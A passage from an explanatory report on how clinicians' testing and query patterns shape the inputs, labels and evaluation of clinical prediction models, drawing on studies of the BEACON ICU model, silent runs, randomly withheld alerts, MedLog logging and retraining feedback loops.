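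Smaller studies suggest that clinicians also change what they ask. *Clinician Use of a General-Purpose Large Language Model in Hospital Medicine* (Souaid, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed hospital clinicians at the Mayo Clinic at the start and end of a two-month pilot of ChatGPT. The median number of prompts per working day fell from 2.0 to 1.5, and the share of respondents who used it for clinical reasoning fell from 55% to 29%, while documentation and summaries became the most common use. Clinicians may have tried it on hard questions and then settled on easier ones. But the surveys were anonymous and had only 20 respondents at the start and 17 at the end, so we can't tell whether the same people changed their use or different people replied.

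*Physician Use of Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) draws on logs of 106,942 queries from 989 physicians in China. The share of queries related to health care rose from 60% to 78% early in the physicians' use. However, this category includes translation and help with research papers, and only 12% of all queries concerned clinical practice. The physicians received free large language model access in return for taking part, which may have encouraged them to use it for whatever they liked.

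Even accurate counts of queries would not show which patients doctors query a model about, which matters most for a risk model. Suppose doctors query a model 100 times a month, twice for each of 50 patients who worry them, and a year later they query it 200 times. They may be checking the same sort of patients four times each, or have added 100 patients whom nobody is worried about, checking each once. In the first case, the patient mix is unchanged, but an evaluation has to deal with more repeated predictions. In the second, two thirds of the patients are new and probably healthier, so PPV is likely to fall. Scout's users ran an average of 2.2 tasks for each of 37,002 patient records, but neither that average nor the rising monthly total shows which change was happening at Duke.

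## What happens to a model that relies on testing patterns when those patterns change?

Because doctors test the patients they are worried about, a model can learn to treat the lack of a recent test as a sign of lower risk. This seems to have happened with an early-warning model in Bern. Other experiments suggest that a change in test ordering usually reduces average accuracy only slightly, but an average can hide errors in the few patients who are about to deteriorate.

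### A risk score that fell as the last blood test aged

The BEACON model predicts circulatory and respiratory failure in the intensive care unit of the University Hospital of Bern, recalculating each patient's risks every five minutes. In *A global log for medical AI*, Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025) analysed 223,840 log records of its predictions for 212 patients over 114 days.

The circulatory model estimates the probability that circulatory failure will begin in the next eight hours. A patient counts as in circulatory failure if their lactate is above 2 millimoles per litre and they either have low blood pressure or are receiving drugs to support their circulation. Monitors record blood pressure automatically, but lactate requires a blood test.

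Noori and colleagues grouped BEACON's predictions from the eight hours before a circulatory failure by the age of the patient's last lactate result. The average predicted risk was 0.18 when the result was less than two hours old and 0.01 when it was more than 22 hours old. All these patients were about to deteriorate, so the low scores were falsely reassuring. Noori and colleagues conclude that BEACON partly uses the time since the last test as a sign of how worried the clinicians are.

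The age of the result may not explain the whole fall, because the two averages come from different moments and partly from different patients. Clinicians probably test more often as a patient gets visibly worse, so the predictions with a fresh lactate may come from sicker patients. Only 72 patients contributed predictions to this analysis. A cleaner test would rerun the model for a single prediction, changing only the recorded age of the lactate result.

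Over the same period, the circulatory model's AUROC was 0.87 for men and 0.81 for women, so a hospital that tracked only the AUROC would have had little reason to suspect a problem.

### How an old result lowers the score

BEACON's circulatory model was developed from an earlier one, which Hyland, Faltys and colleagues built from the same unit's records and described in *Machine learning for early prediction of circulatory failure* (2019). In the earlier model, the age of a test result can affect the score in two ways.

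The model relies on testing patterns directly through inputs that describe them. For each vital sign and laboratory test, it receives the time since the last measurement and the share of time points during the stay that had a measurement. Some of these inputs mattered a lot. For INR, a test of blood clotting, the timing and frequency of testing ranked above the results in importance.

Testing patterns affect the model indirectly through the lactate values estimated between tests. The model needs a value every five minutes, so the software fills the gaps. It first keeps the last result for roughly as long as the usual interval between tests. It then moves the value in a straight line towards the patient's recent median and leaves it there until the next test.

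Suppose lactate tests are typically four hours apart, with an interquartile range of two hours. Under the published formula, the software would hold the last result for six hours, then take another 16 hours to bring it to the patient's median. If a patient's lactate had been steady at 1.2 and then came back at 3, the model's input would return to 1.2 after 22 hours without a new test, as if the patient had recovered.

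When Hyland and colleagues removed the model's 20 most important variables one at a time, only the loss of lactate noticeably reduced performance. They expected that more frequent lactate tests would improve the model and help it detect deterioration earlier.

### Why the developers' own test missed the problem

Before deployment, the developers checked whether the model depended on how often staff took measurements. According to Noori and colleagues, the developers resampled the test data to imitate measurements at uniform intervals and found only a minor effect. But the test data excluded time points when the patient's lactate or blood pressure was unknown, which is when an old result could do the most harm.

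The labelling rules in the 2019 paper show how this happens. Suppose a patient has a normal lactate at 8 a.m. on Monday and a raised one at 6 a.m. on Tuesday. The level crossed the threshold at some unknown time in between. Because the gap is longer than six hours, the rules carry the normal result forward three hours and the raised result back three. They treat the patient's state from 11 a.m. to 3 a.m. as unknown and exclude those 16 hours from both training and evaluation.

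If Tuesday's result had been normal too, they would have assumed that lactate stayed normal between the two results and kept the whole gap. The data therefore included many old lactate results from patients who stayed well. Among patients who deteriorated, old results remained mainly where lactate was already high. Resampling these data could not show how the model would score a patient whose lactate had risen unnoticed.

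The same exclusions may have helped cause the problem. Clinicians test stable patients less often, so a model would learn to associate old results with safety even without the exclusions. The labelling rule probably strengthened that association by removing many of the counterexamples. In live use there are no exclusions, and every patient gets a new score every five minutes.

### Did the alarms lead to more tests?

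BEACON raises an alarm when its score passes a threshold. Noori and colleagues counted only alarms that followed at least eight hours without one. They compared lactate testing after these alarms with testing in control periods. They drew the control periods at random from the same patient's stay, within a 72-hour window around the alarm. Clinicians tested lactate within four hours after 74% of alarms, compared with 60% of control periods.

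After adjustment for the time since the last test, a patient who had not yet had a new test was 1.84 times as likely to get one at any given moment after an alarm as in a control period (hazard ratio 1.84, 95% confidence interval 1.29 to 2.62).

One would expect this if doctors ordered lactate tests to check the alarms, but Noori and colleagues point out that it does not prove they did. When a patient gets worse, a drop in blood pressure may set off the alarm and also lead a doctor at the bedside to order a test. Comparing each patient with themselves accounts for differences between patients, but not for changes in one patient from hour to hour. A raised lactate could also set off the alarm and lead the doctor to plan a repeat test, and the analysis adjusted for the age of the last result but not for its level.

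A better comparison may be possible, because BEACON was running in a randomised trial in which parts of the intensive care unit switch between having alerts and not having them. All 212 patients came from the group with alerts. If the software also scores patients silently in the other group, researchers could compare testing after alarms clinicians saw with testing after alarms they did not see. The EAGLE trial used this approach to measure how its ECG alerts affected the use of heart scans.

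### Could the model and the clinicians reinforce each other?

If alarms do prompt tests, they also change BEACON's later inputs. Suppose a patient's blood pressure drops and the alarm sounds. The doctor orders a lactate test, and the next score uses a result only minutes old. If lactate is raised, the score stays high and the patient keeps getting attention. If it is normal, the score may fall, this time because a new result supports a lower risk.

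Suppose another patient is slowly getting worse and no alarm sounds. The doctor is reassured and puts off the next lactate test. The model associates an older result with lower risk, so the score falls as the last result ages, making an alarm even less likely. The doctor could then take the continued lack of an alarm as a further sign that the patient is well.

Noori and colleagues found that scores were lower when the lactate result was older and that tests were more common after alarms. These are two parts of this loop, but showing the loop itself would require evidence that tests prompted by alarms changed later scores, or that clinicians tested less because no alarm had sounded. The study also did not show that the low scores harmed anyone.

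Several things would weaken the loop in practice. Routine blood draws update the lactate result regardless of the score, and doctors and nurses worry about patients for reasons other than the score. After an alarm, the software suppresses further alarms for a while, and for longer if the patient's risk stays high, so a higher score does not always trigger another alarm.

Long gaps should also be rare in the patients who had alarms. If patients had the same 60% chance of a test in every four-hour period, only about 1% would go 20 hours without one. In reality the chance varies, and the gaps will occur mostly in patients who seem stable, for whom an early warning would be most useful.

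### Testing a model against the worst change in ordering

Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2021), in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, developed a way to use one hospital's data to estimate, before deployment, how much a change in test ordering could worsen a model's predictions. The method searches for the change in ordering that would cause the most errors while the patients stay the same.

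Let Z stand for the patient characteristics that must not change, W for whether clinicians ordered the test, and V for everything else, including the test's result. The data then follow

P(Z) × P(W | Z) × P(V | W, Z)

The method changes only the middle term, which describes how clinicians decide whom to test. It does this by selecting a share s of the patients so that the model makes as many errors as possible among them. The selection may use only Z and W, and it must keep the same share s of every kind of patient. If h is the probability of keeping a patient, the worst-case error is the largest possible value of

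E[h(W,Z) × error] / s, where E[h | Z] = s

For example, take 100 patients of the same age and sex, none of whom has sepsis. Clinicians tested 11 of them. The model is wrong for 20% of the tested patients and 5% of the untested ones, so it is wrong for 6.7% overall. If s is one half, the worst selection keeps all 11 tested patients and 39 of the others. This raises the ordering rate from 11% to 22% and the error rate from 6.7% to 8.3%. A smaller s allows a more extreme change.

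Subbaswamy and colleagues applied the method to a sepsis model based on 278,947 emergency visits to Hospital A, where 2.1% of patients had sepsis. The model used vital signs, age, sex, white-cell count and lactate, and whether clinicians had ordered each of the two blood tests. They fixed age, sex and sepsis status and let the ordering vary. They checked the estimate at Hospital B, which was in the same health network and had similar patients but ordered lactate for 23% of them, compared with 11% at Hospital A.

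The model was less accurate at Hospital B, where its accuracy roughly matched the estimated worst case for a 23% ordering rate. But the loss was small, and Subbaswamy and colleagues concluded that the model was safe to use under a wide range of ordering patterns. It was also more accurate than qSOFA, a simple bedside score, in every worst-case group they examined.

The model did worst where lactate testing had little or no connection with sepsis. This makes sense if it had learned to use a lactate order as a sign that clinicians suspected sepsis, since an order is a weaker sign of suspicion when testing is routine.

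### Why a small loss of accuracy may still matter

Accuracy is a weak measure for a rare condition. With sepsis in 2.1% of patients, a model that never flagged anyone would be 97.9% accurate. If a change in ordering made a model miss half the septic patients it had previously caught, its accuracy would fall by at most about one percentage point. The worst case for accuracy therefore depends mostly on false alarms among patients without sepsis. Errors like BEACON's, where the score is too low in untested patients who are deteriorating, would hardly affect it.

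The method also assumes that newly tested patients resemble already tested patients of the same age, sex and sepsis status. When a hospital doubles its testing, the extra patients probably look healthier and have lower lactate levels than those doctors were already testing. Reweighting old records cannot add these patients. The check at Hospital B is therefore valuable because its data came from real ordering decisions, but it covers only one hospital. Sepsis was also slightly more common there (2.8%), which could have lowered accuracy a little even if ordering had no effect.

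Subbaswamy and colleagues also evaluated a second model, trained to withstand changes in test ordering. They estimated the probability of each patient's ordering pattern from age, sex and sepsis status, and weighted the patient by the inverse of that probability. In the weighted data, orders are roughly unrelated to sepsis, so the model is less likely to rely on them.

This model held up better as the changes became more extreme, but its advantage was statistically clear only when the worst-case group had shrunk to a tenth of the patients or fewer. For a hospital that expected its ordering rate only to double, the special training would have made little measurable difference to accuracy.

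### Do testing patterns mean the same thing in other hospitals?

Pike (2026), in *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction*, tested the value of observation patterns more directly, using models that predicted death in hospital from data on the first 48 hours of an intensive-care stay. One version received mainly the latest value of each measurement. A second added trajectories, meaning how the values had changed and how much they varied, and a third added observation patterns.

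Pike trained the models on 7,762 patients from the Boston hospital behind the MIMIC databases. One test set contained 21,682 later patients from the same hospital, and the other contained 43,878 patients from 204 other American hospitals. These are the AUROCs:

| Inputs | Same hospital, later patients | 204 other hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Latest values | 0.849 | 0.790 |
| Latest values and trajectories | 0.870 | 0.819 |
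| Latest values, trajectories and observation patterns | 0.876 | 0.818 |

On average, trajectories improved predictions in both settings, but observation patterns improved them only in the hospital where the model had learned those patterns. The effect of adding observation patterns varied widely among the other hospitals, with predictions improving in 48% of them.

Pike also found that the value of testing patterns can carry over to other hospitals. When the training data came from the many hospitals, observation patterns improved predictions both in hospitals left out of training and in Boston. This held when Pike cut the training set to 7,762 patients, so its size cannot explain the difference. Adding more Boston patients to the original training set did not produce a clear benefit elsewhere. A model trained on many ways of testing may learn which patterns signal illness everywhere, though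 the two databases also differ in their patients and in how they define some variables.

### What happens when measurements disappear

Pike's main measure was log loss, which is higher when a model gave a lower probability to what happened. For a patient who died, the loss is 1.61 if the model predicted a 20% risk of death and 0.22 if it predicted 80%. Adding trajectories lowered the average loss by 0.014 in the 204 hospitals.

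To see how much the timing of measurements matters, Pike deleted about three quarters of each patient's measurements from these hospitals' records. The remaining measurements were either selected at random or spread across the 48 hours. Spreading them out lowered the loss by 0.007 for the model with trajectories and by 0.043 for the model that also used observation patterns. The number of measurements was the same either way, so the second model was much more sensitive to when staff had taken them. Deleting the final 12 hours of measurements, instead of the same number at random, raised its loss by 0.032, compared with 0.007 for the model without observation patterns.

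Pike then trained models on the many hospitals' own data and tried two remedies for missing measurements. Recalibration rescales a model's predicted probabilities, while retraining rebuilds the model from equally reduced records. The table shows how much observation patterns changed the loss, in thousandths. A negative number means the patterns improved the predictions.

| Measurements available | Original models | Recalibrated | Retrained |
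|---|---|---|---|
| All | −4.0 | | |
| A random half | −0.7 | −2.3 | −3.8 |
| A random quarter | +5.0 | −0.2 | −4.1 |
| All but the final 12 hours | +18.0 | +7.8 | |

When only a quarter of the measurements remained, using observation patterns made the original model's predictions worse, but retraining restored the patterns' full benefit. The patterns still contained useful information, but the relationships the original model had learned from fuller records no longer held. Recalibration worked after a moderate loss of measurements, but not when the most recent ones were missing.

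However, the retrained models did worse on complete records. In Pike's tests, the loss was 3.5 thousandths higher for the model retrained on half of the measurements and 17.5 thousandths higher for the one retrained on a quarter. A hospital that retrained its model during a temporary shortage of tests would therefore have a worse model once testing returned to normal.

Clinicians do not drop measurements at random, as Pike acknowledges. If a hospital cut back on repeat tests, doctors would mostly skip them in patients who seemed stable, and the remaining tests might become a clearer sign of concern. The experiment shows that a mismatch between training and use can do harm, but the effect could be much larger or smaller on a real ward.

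### Should developers drop observation patterns or keep retraining?

Even where observation patterns help, the benefit is modest. In Boston they raised the AUROC by 0.006, compared with 0.022 for trajectories. A developer who has data from only one hospital and wants to sell the model to other hospitals should probably leave observation patterns out.

Keeping testing patterns as predictors is easier to justify if the training data cover many hospitals, or if a hospital builds its own model and can retrain it. But someone has to notice that testing has changed, and until the model is retrained, patients get scores from the old one. Retraining also requires outcome data. Pike predicted death, which hospitals record for everyone, whereas BEACON's definition of circulatory failure includes a lactate result. If doctors order fewer lactate tests, the hospital has fewer reliable labels for retraining.

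A prediction can also use testing patterns without relying on them completely. Pike combined the predictions of the Boston models with and without observation patterns, and chose the weights using patients from the other hospitals. The weight on the model with observation patterns fell from 0.50 with complete records to 0.26 with half of the measurements and 0.09 with a quarter. The combination had a lower loss than the recalibrated model with observation patterns in all three cases, but a hospital would still need recent outcomes to set the weights.

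*Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* proposes a neural network that jointly predicts survival, the time between observations, and which values will be missing. Learning the testing process explicitly is meant to help the network transfer better to places where that process differs. The network outperformed models that did not account for the testing process when predicting deaths in MIMIC-III, but those data come from a single hospital.

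Leaving observation patterns out of a model that raises alarms seems safer, because including them helps only a little, the alarms may change how clinicians test, and the resulting errors affect patients whom nobody is watching closely. But removing the age of the lactate result from BEACON's inputs would not be enough. The model would then treat a normal result from yesterday much like one from ten minutes ago, and could still miss a patient whose lactate had risen since.

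The software could instead withhold a score when the data are too old to support it, and show the clinician the reason. The Bern unit already does something similar with new patients. Noori and colleagues found that 16.5% of BEACON's alarms came in the first hour after admission, when the model has little data, and that these alarms were about as frequent in patients who stayed stable as in those who later deteriorated. The unit stopped sending them to doctors. When a lactate result is too old, the software could similarly withhold the score and prompt for a new test, which would also provide the missing input.

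## How can a hospital tell a failing model from a changed set of cases?

A model's measured AUROC can fall because the model has got worse or because clinicians have changed the cases the hospital uses to check it. Corbin and colleagues showed how easily a change in cases can look like a failing model. They trained three models on Stanford records to predict, when a clinician orders a blood test, whether the result will be abnormal. The tests were haematocrit (the share of the blood made up of red cells), troponin and sodium, with one model for each.

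They then used 10,000 orders of each kind from 2020 to simulate a hospital using these models to discourage unnecessary tests. An alert would advise against a test if the predicted probability of an abnormal result was above a limit such as 90%, or below the matching limit of 10%. The researchers assumed that flagged tests would not take place, so they deleted nearly all of those tests' results and recalculated the AUROC from the rest.

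The new AUROC was up to 20% below the true one, although the models and patients had not changed. The alerts had removed the easiest cases, as in the earlier hard-case scenario. Corbin and colleagues warn that a drop this large could lead a hospital to abandon a model that was working as intended.

As the limits moved from 99% and 1% towards 50%, alerts became more common, and the measured AUROC first fell and then rose again towards the true value. It rose because the researchers had let a random 5% of flagged tests go ahead. Once the alerts covered nearly every order, these tests supplied most of the remaining labels, and this small random sample gave a more accurate AUROC than the larger selected samples had.

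### Withholding a random share of the alerts

Corbin and colleagues propose a correction that deliberately creates such a random sample. When the model flags an order, the software withholds the alert in a fixed share of cases, such as 5%, chosen at random. Without the alert, the clinician goes ahead with the test, and the result provides a label for the prediction.

Suppose clinicians place 10,000 orders and the model flags 1,000 of them. The software shows 950 alerts and withholds 50. The evaluator counts each of the 50 withheld cases 20 times (1 divided by 0.05) and each of the 9,000 unflagged cases once, which brings the total back to 10,000. In the simulations, this weighting recovered the true AUROC at every setting.

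The evaluator must also discard any results from the 950 orders with an alert. Clinicians override alerts mostly for patients who worry them, so including those results would bring back the selection that the random choice removed. For the same reason, the evaluator cannot use an estimate of how often clinicians follow the alerts as the weight.

The main drawback is that withholding few alerts gives an imprecise estimate of the model's error rate. Suppose the model predicted a normal result for 1,000 flagged orders and was wrong about 50 of them (5%). If the hospital withheld 5% of the alerts, the evaluator would expect two or three errors among the 50 withheld cases but could easily find none or five, for an estimated error rate of 0% or 10%. Withholding 20% of the alerts would halve the typical error in this estimate, but 200 patients would go without the alert instead of 50. The hospital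 could get the same precision by keeping the share at 5% and waiting for 4,000 flagged orders.

Withholding an alert matters little if the alert is meant to prevent an unnecessary blood test, because the patient just has the test the doctor had planned. Withholding a sepsis alert is much harder to justify.

The weights are right only if clinicians treat withheld cases as they would if the alert did not exist. A doctor who has seen many alerts against repeat sodium tests may start to cancel those tests without an alert. Doctors also drop some orders for other reasons, as they did with 35% of HbA1c orders in the UCLA control group. If withheld cases lose their labels in either way, a weight of 20 is too low, and the remaining labels may again come from a selected group.

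Weighting also cannot restore orders that nobody places. If doctors stop thinking of sodium tests for stable patients, the model never runs for those patients. The weighted AUROC would still be correct for the orders doctors place, but no longer comparable with last year's.

### When clinicians treat the patients a model flags

Treatment causes a different problem because it can change the label instead of removing it. In *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022) studied models that predict what will happen to a patient under ordinary care. If a clinician gives a flagged patient extra treatment, nobody learns what would have happened without it. Calculating the AUROC only from patients who had no extra treatment would be misleading, because most of them have low predicted risks.

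Feng and colleagues therefore monitor calibration. Among untreated patients with the same predicted risk, they check whether the observed frequency of the outcome changes over time. This works under either of two conditions:

- Treated and untreated patients with the same predicted risk would have done equally well under ordinary care, after allowing for any other recorded factors that clinicians considered.
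- Clinicians choose whom to treat partly on unrecorded signs, but the resulting bias stays constant. For example, untreated patients with a true average risk of 20% might always appear to have a risk of 15%, because doctors treat those who look worst. If the observed figure then rises to 25%, the risk has still risen by ten points.

A cumulative sum chart is used to detect a change by keeping a running total of the differences between observed and expected outcomes. Chance differences tend to cancel out, but a persistent error adds up until the total passes a limit and sets off an alarm.

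The researchers simulated how clinicians' trust in the model affects the time to an alarm. With no trust, treatment was unrelated to the prediction. With "calibrated" trust, a patient with a predicted risk of 70% had a 70% chance of treatment. With over-trust, clinicians treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50% and almost nobody below it. When risk changed most among the highest-risk patients, more trust delayed detection substantially, because clinicians had treated most of the patients whose outcomes would have revealed the problem. When risk changed equally at both ends of the scale, trust made little difference and may even have sped up detection.

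The more closely clinicians follow a model, the less a hospital may learn from ordinary records about whether the model's high predictions are still right. Feng and colleagues suggest warning clinicians against relying too much on the model or, where ethical, withholding its recommendations for some randomly chosen patients.

A change in clinicians' trust can also directly hide a decline in the model's performance. In the worst case the researchers simulated, clinicians began to rely more on unrecorded signs just as the model got worse, and the chance of detecting the decline fell by 30%. The researchers think this timing is unlikely, since clinicians would have to know when the decline began.

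They also tried the method on a model that predicts nausea and vomiting after surgery, using past records from San Francisco. Monitoring began in December 2019. The chart started rising in May 2020, and the alarm came late that year. By then the anaesthesia department had changed how it gave anti-nausea drugs, the pandemic had changed which patients had surgery, and the virus had affected many patients' health. The alarm was probably justified, but a chart like this cannot show which change caused it.

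Ignoring treatment can even produce an alarm for the wrong reason. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) simulated a model that predicts unplanned readmissions within 30 days. One monitoring method tracked the recorded positive and negative predictive values (PPV and NPV) without allowing for treatment. It gave the fastest alarm when risk changed in all patients, but partly because PPV had already dropped when clinicians began to act on the predictions. In some other scenarios it was one of the slowest. Among the methods that allowed for treatment, those that checked for over-confident predictions detected changes most reliably.

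### How many cases would show that the model changes outcomes?

Comparing patients whose alerts appeared with patients whose alerts the software withheld can show whether the model's use affects the outcome. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, worked out how many cases this kind of test needs. If a and b are the outcome rates in two groups of equal size, each group needs at least

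3.84 × [2(a + b) − (a + b)²] / [2(a − b)²]

cases, using the usual 5% limit on false alarms. If the alert lowers the outcome rate from 15% to 10%, the formula gives 336 patients per group. If it lowers the rate only from 11% to 10%, it gives about 7,200. Both figures are optimistic, because with that many patients the test would detect the difference only about half the time.

The original method assigns the predictions themselves at random, which would be unacceptable for most clinical models. Withholding alerts is a milder version, but the same arithmetic suggests that a single hospital may never detect a small effect. A negative result would therefore be weak evidence that treatment had not changed the labels.

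### A trial run that clinicians cannot see

A hospital can avoid all these reactions by running a model silently, so that it makes predictions but nobody sees them. In the DEPLOYR study, Corbin and colleagues did this at Stanford with twelve models that predicted abnormal blood results. From 11 January to 15 February 2023, each model ran whenever a clinician signed an order for the test whose result it predicted.

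All twelve models did worse than in the retrospective test on stored records from earlier years. The AUROC fell by between one and eight percentage points, and by nearly five on average. These five models show the range:

| Test | Abnormal, retrospective | Abnormal, silent run | AUROC, retrospective | AUROC, silent run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calcium | 11% | 11% | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Haemoglobin | 50% | 47% | 0.88 | 0.83 |
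| White cells | 29% | 27% | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Potassium | 6% | 8% | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Sodium | 12% | 17% | 0.79 | 0.71 |

Corbin and colleagues offer three possible causes. The data may have drifted since the earlier years. Some entries in the stored records may not have been available when the clinician placed the order. And the researchers could only imperfectly match items in the live record system to those in the research database. The models performed better when more of their inputs were available, which fits the second and third explanations.

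The patients with a magnesium test were also older, averaging 62 years in the silent run compared with 53 in the earlier data. A hospital could separate these causes by waiting until the stored records were complete and then rerunning the model on the same orders. If the AUROC recovered, the live data feed had caused the drop. If it stayed low, the cause would have to be the patients or how the inputs relate to the results.

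The silent run provides a fairer baseline for later monitoring. If Stanford had launched the sodium model immediately and compared its AUROC with the retrospective 0.79, staff might have blamed clinicians' response to the model for an eight-point drop that occurred before any clinician had seen a prediction. But a silent run cannot show how clinicians might change their behaviour once they see predictions, for example by making extra queries, skipping tests or treating patients earlier.

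### A record of who queries the model, when and for whom

After launch, the hospital needs a record of how people use the model. The Bern findings about BEACON came from logs in a format called MedLog, which Noori and colleagues propose as a standard for medical AI. Each time a model runs, the software creates a record with nine fields:

| Field | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Header | When the model ran and when the software fetched its inputs |
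| Model | The model and its version |
| User | The person or automated process that started the run |
| Target | The patient the prediction is about |
| Inputs | The data the model received |
| Artifacts | Intermediate results, such as measures of uncertainty |
| Outputs | The prediction or advice shown to people |
| Outcomes | What clinicians did and what happened to the patient |
| Feedback | Users' ratings and comments |

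The header, user and target fields describe the query pattern, so an evaluator can use them to tell whether a rise in queries comes from new patients, repeated checks or a few heavy users. The evaluator can use the model field to rule out a software update as the cause. The software adds outcomes to a record as they become available, so the evaluator can also track the share of predictions that never get an outcome.

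Noori and colleagues acknowledge that attributing a query to one clinician is harder on a ward, where a team shares the work, than in an outpatient clinic. The log has no field for the clinician's reason for the query. It also omits patients nobody asked about, so the hospital must compare it with the full list of admissions.

One of the MedLog pilots, in New York, shows how such a log can reveal a group of unusual cases. The model predicted whether patients would miss an appointment, and the log covered 2.9 million predictions. Patients missed 58.5% of evening appointments, but the model's average predicted risk for them was 31.7%. Evening appointments made up less than 0.1% of the total, so this error hardly affected the overall results. Women's health accounted for 42% of evening appointments but only 6% of those at other times. If the clinics moved many more appointments to the evening,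 overall calibration would worsen even if the model stayed the same.

### Is the AUROC what these cases should produce?

Once the hospital knows that its cases have changed, it can estimate how much of the difference in performance this change explains. *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models* (Nieboer, van der Ploeg and Steyerberg, 2016) describes a benchmark, the AUROC the model would have on the new cases if all its probabilities were right. The evaluator uses a computer to simulate an outcome for each patient with the probability the model predicted, so a patient with a 20% risk gets the outcome in about one simulation in five. The evaluator then calculates the model's AUROC on the simulated outcomes, repeats the process at least 100 times and averages the results.

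In one of their simulations, the AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.88 when the patients became more alike. The benchmark was also about 0.88, so the change in case mix explained the drop. In another, the AUROC stayed at 0.92, but the benchmark was 0.96. The model had become less accurate, but the patients had also become more varied, which kept the AUROC from falling. A hospital that tracked only the AUROC would have raised a false alarm in the first simulation and missed a real problem in the second.

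The benchmark can mislead if clinicians choose whom to test partly based on signs that aren't recorded. In the earlier example of 2,000 patients with predicted risks of 10% and 40%, the observed AUROC among tested patients was 0.48, while the benchmark for those patients was 0.58. A hospital using this check would conclude that the model was failing, even though its probabilities were exactly right.

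A related method, from *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025), splits the change in a model's error rate into two parts. It first estimates what the error rate would be if only the mix of patients had changed and each kind of patient had the same error rate as before. It attributes any remaining difference to a change in how the inputs relate to the outcome.

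Suppose 80% of last year's queries were for patients with a recent abnormal result, and the model was wrong for 20% of these and 5% of the others, or 17% overall. This year, only 40% of queries are for patients with a recent abnormal result. The old error rates would give 11% overall, but the hospital observes 14%. The overall error rate has fallen by three points, but the change in cases alone should have lowered it by six, so the model has become worse within similar groups of patients.

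Singh and colleagues also test whether either part of the change has caused a large drop in performance in any sizeable subgroup. Their method, like any that splits the change this way, needs similar patients in both periods. If nobody used the model on apparently healthy patients last year, the hospital has no old error rate to apply to them. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) therefore compares the relationship between inputs and outcomes only for the kinds of cases that appear in both periods.

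A model may be unsuitable for its new patients even when a change in cases explains its drop in accuracy. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024) examined a readmission model whose accuracy fell from 70% among patients in general to 53% among those with heart failure. The drop came mainly from the different patient mix, but the model was still wrong for almost half of the patients with heart failure.

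### A fixed comparison for changing queries

The most useful addition to these checks would be a frozen copy of the model that runs for every patient at fixed times, with its predictions hidden from clinicians. Clinicians would query the live version as usual. Because the copy and its schedule stay the same, its predictions provide a stable comparison for the queries clinicians choose to make.

Suppose the average predicted risk among queried patients falls from 30% in January to 18% in June. If the average in the silent run stays at 10%, clinicians have probably started to query the model for lower-risk patients. If the average in the silent run also falls, from 10% to 6%, the hospital's patients or the model's inputs have changed. The evaluator can then check characteristics that do not depend on test orders, such as age and type of admission, and count the inputs that are missing or out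 of date.

The extra computing should be affordable. Cloud computing for Stanford's twelve silent models cost less than $300 in total, although the staff to maintain such a system cost much more. But some on-demand models could not run this way. The Sepsis ImmunoScore, for example, needs recent results from tests that most patients never have.

As with any scheduled model, clinicians would still influence the silent copy's inputs and outcomes, and many of its predictions would have no label. The evaluator could use routine morning blood draws to check the copy's accuracy. If alerts discourage those tests too, as SmartAlert's do, the hospital would also have to withhold some alerts at random.

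The table summarizes these checks. Several causes can act at once. A real decline is the hardest to establish because a change in clinicians' unrecorded reasons for testing can look the same.

| Possible cause | Sign | Check that separates it |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians query the model for different patients | Predicted risks change among queried patients but not in the silent run on everyone | Use the log to see who queries the model, when and for whom, then apply last year's error rates to this year's mix of patients |
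| Labels go missing | A smaller share of predictions gets a label, especially where alerts appear | Withhold a random share of alerts and weight those cases |
| Inputs change | More values are missing or old, and predictions in the silent run change although the patients seem similar | Rerun the same predictions with complete records, or change only the suspect input |
| Treatment prevents the outcome | PPV falls as clinicians act on more of the flags | Compare outcomes between patients with shown and withheld alerts |
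| The model has really declined | Errors increase among similar patients with complete inputs, even where no alert appeared | Test the frozen copy on results from routine blood draws and randomly withheld alerts, and compare it with the silent run before launch |

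## What happens when a model is retrained on data its own use has shaped?

Hospitals retrain models on recent data because patients, treatments and record systems change. But if a hospital has been using a model, its recent data lack the results of tests that clinicians skipped in response to the model's predictions, and include high-risk patients who did well because a prediction led to treatment.

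### When the skipped tests are missing

Suppose 1,000 patients have the same values for every input to a model, and 100 of them (10%) would have an abnormal result on a blood test. The model gives all 1,000 a 10% risk, and the hospital's software advises against the test whenever the risk is below 15%. Doctors mostly follow the advice but still test 200 patients who look unwell, and 60 of these results are abnormal.

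The hospital then retrains the model on the tested patients. Because the records look identical, the new version gives everyone a 30% risk. It seems well calibrated on the tested patients, since 30% of them had abnormal results. But only 40 of the 800 untested patients (5%) would have had an abnormal result, so the predicted risk is six times too high for them. Counting the untested patients as normal would not fix this, because the model would then predict 6%, while the true rate across all 1,000 patients is 10%.

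The error would also disappear and return. A 30% risk is above the software's limit, so the advice stops, doctors test all 1,000 patients again, and the next retraining brings the prediction back to 10%. The advice then returns, along with the gaps in the data. The hospital could alternate between two versions of the model even though its patients had not changed.

### When treatment changes the outcome

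Treatment can cause the same alternation, as Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020) show in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*. Take a group of similar patients and let h(r) be the share who have the outcome when clinicians act on a predicted risk of r. A model retrained on these patients will predict h(r), clinicians will act on that, and so on:

next prediction = h(current prediction)

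A higher prediction prompts more treatment, so h falls as r rises, and only one prediction reproduces itself.

*Holdouts set for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a patient whose risk is 50% without treatment and 10% with it. Suppose there are many such patients, and doctors treat a share of them equal to the predicted risk. If the model predicts a risk of r, the average risk after doctors act on the prediction is 0.5 − 0.4r. The first model correctly predicts the untreated risk of 50%. Each later version is retrained on outcomes under the previous one, and these versions predict 30%, 38% and 35% before settling at about 36%. That prediction matches the observed outcomes, but it is neither the untreated risk nor the treated one. Doctors now treat 36% of these patients instead of half, although the patients need treatment as much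 as before.

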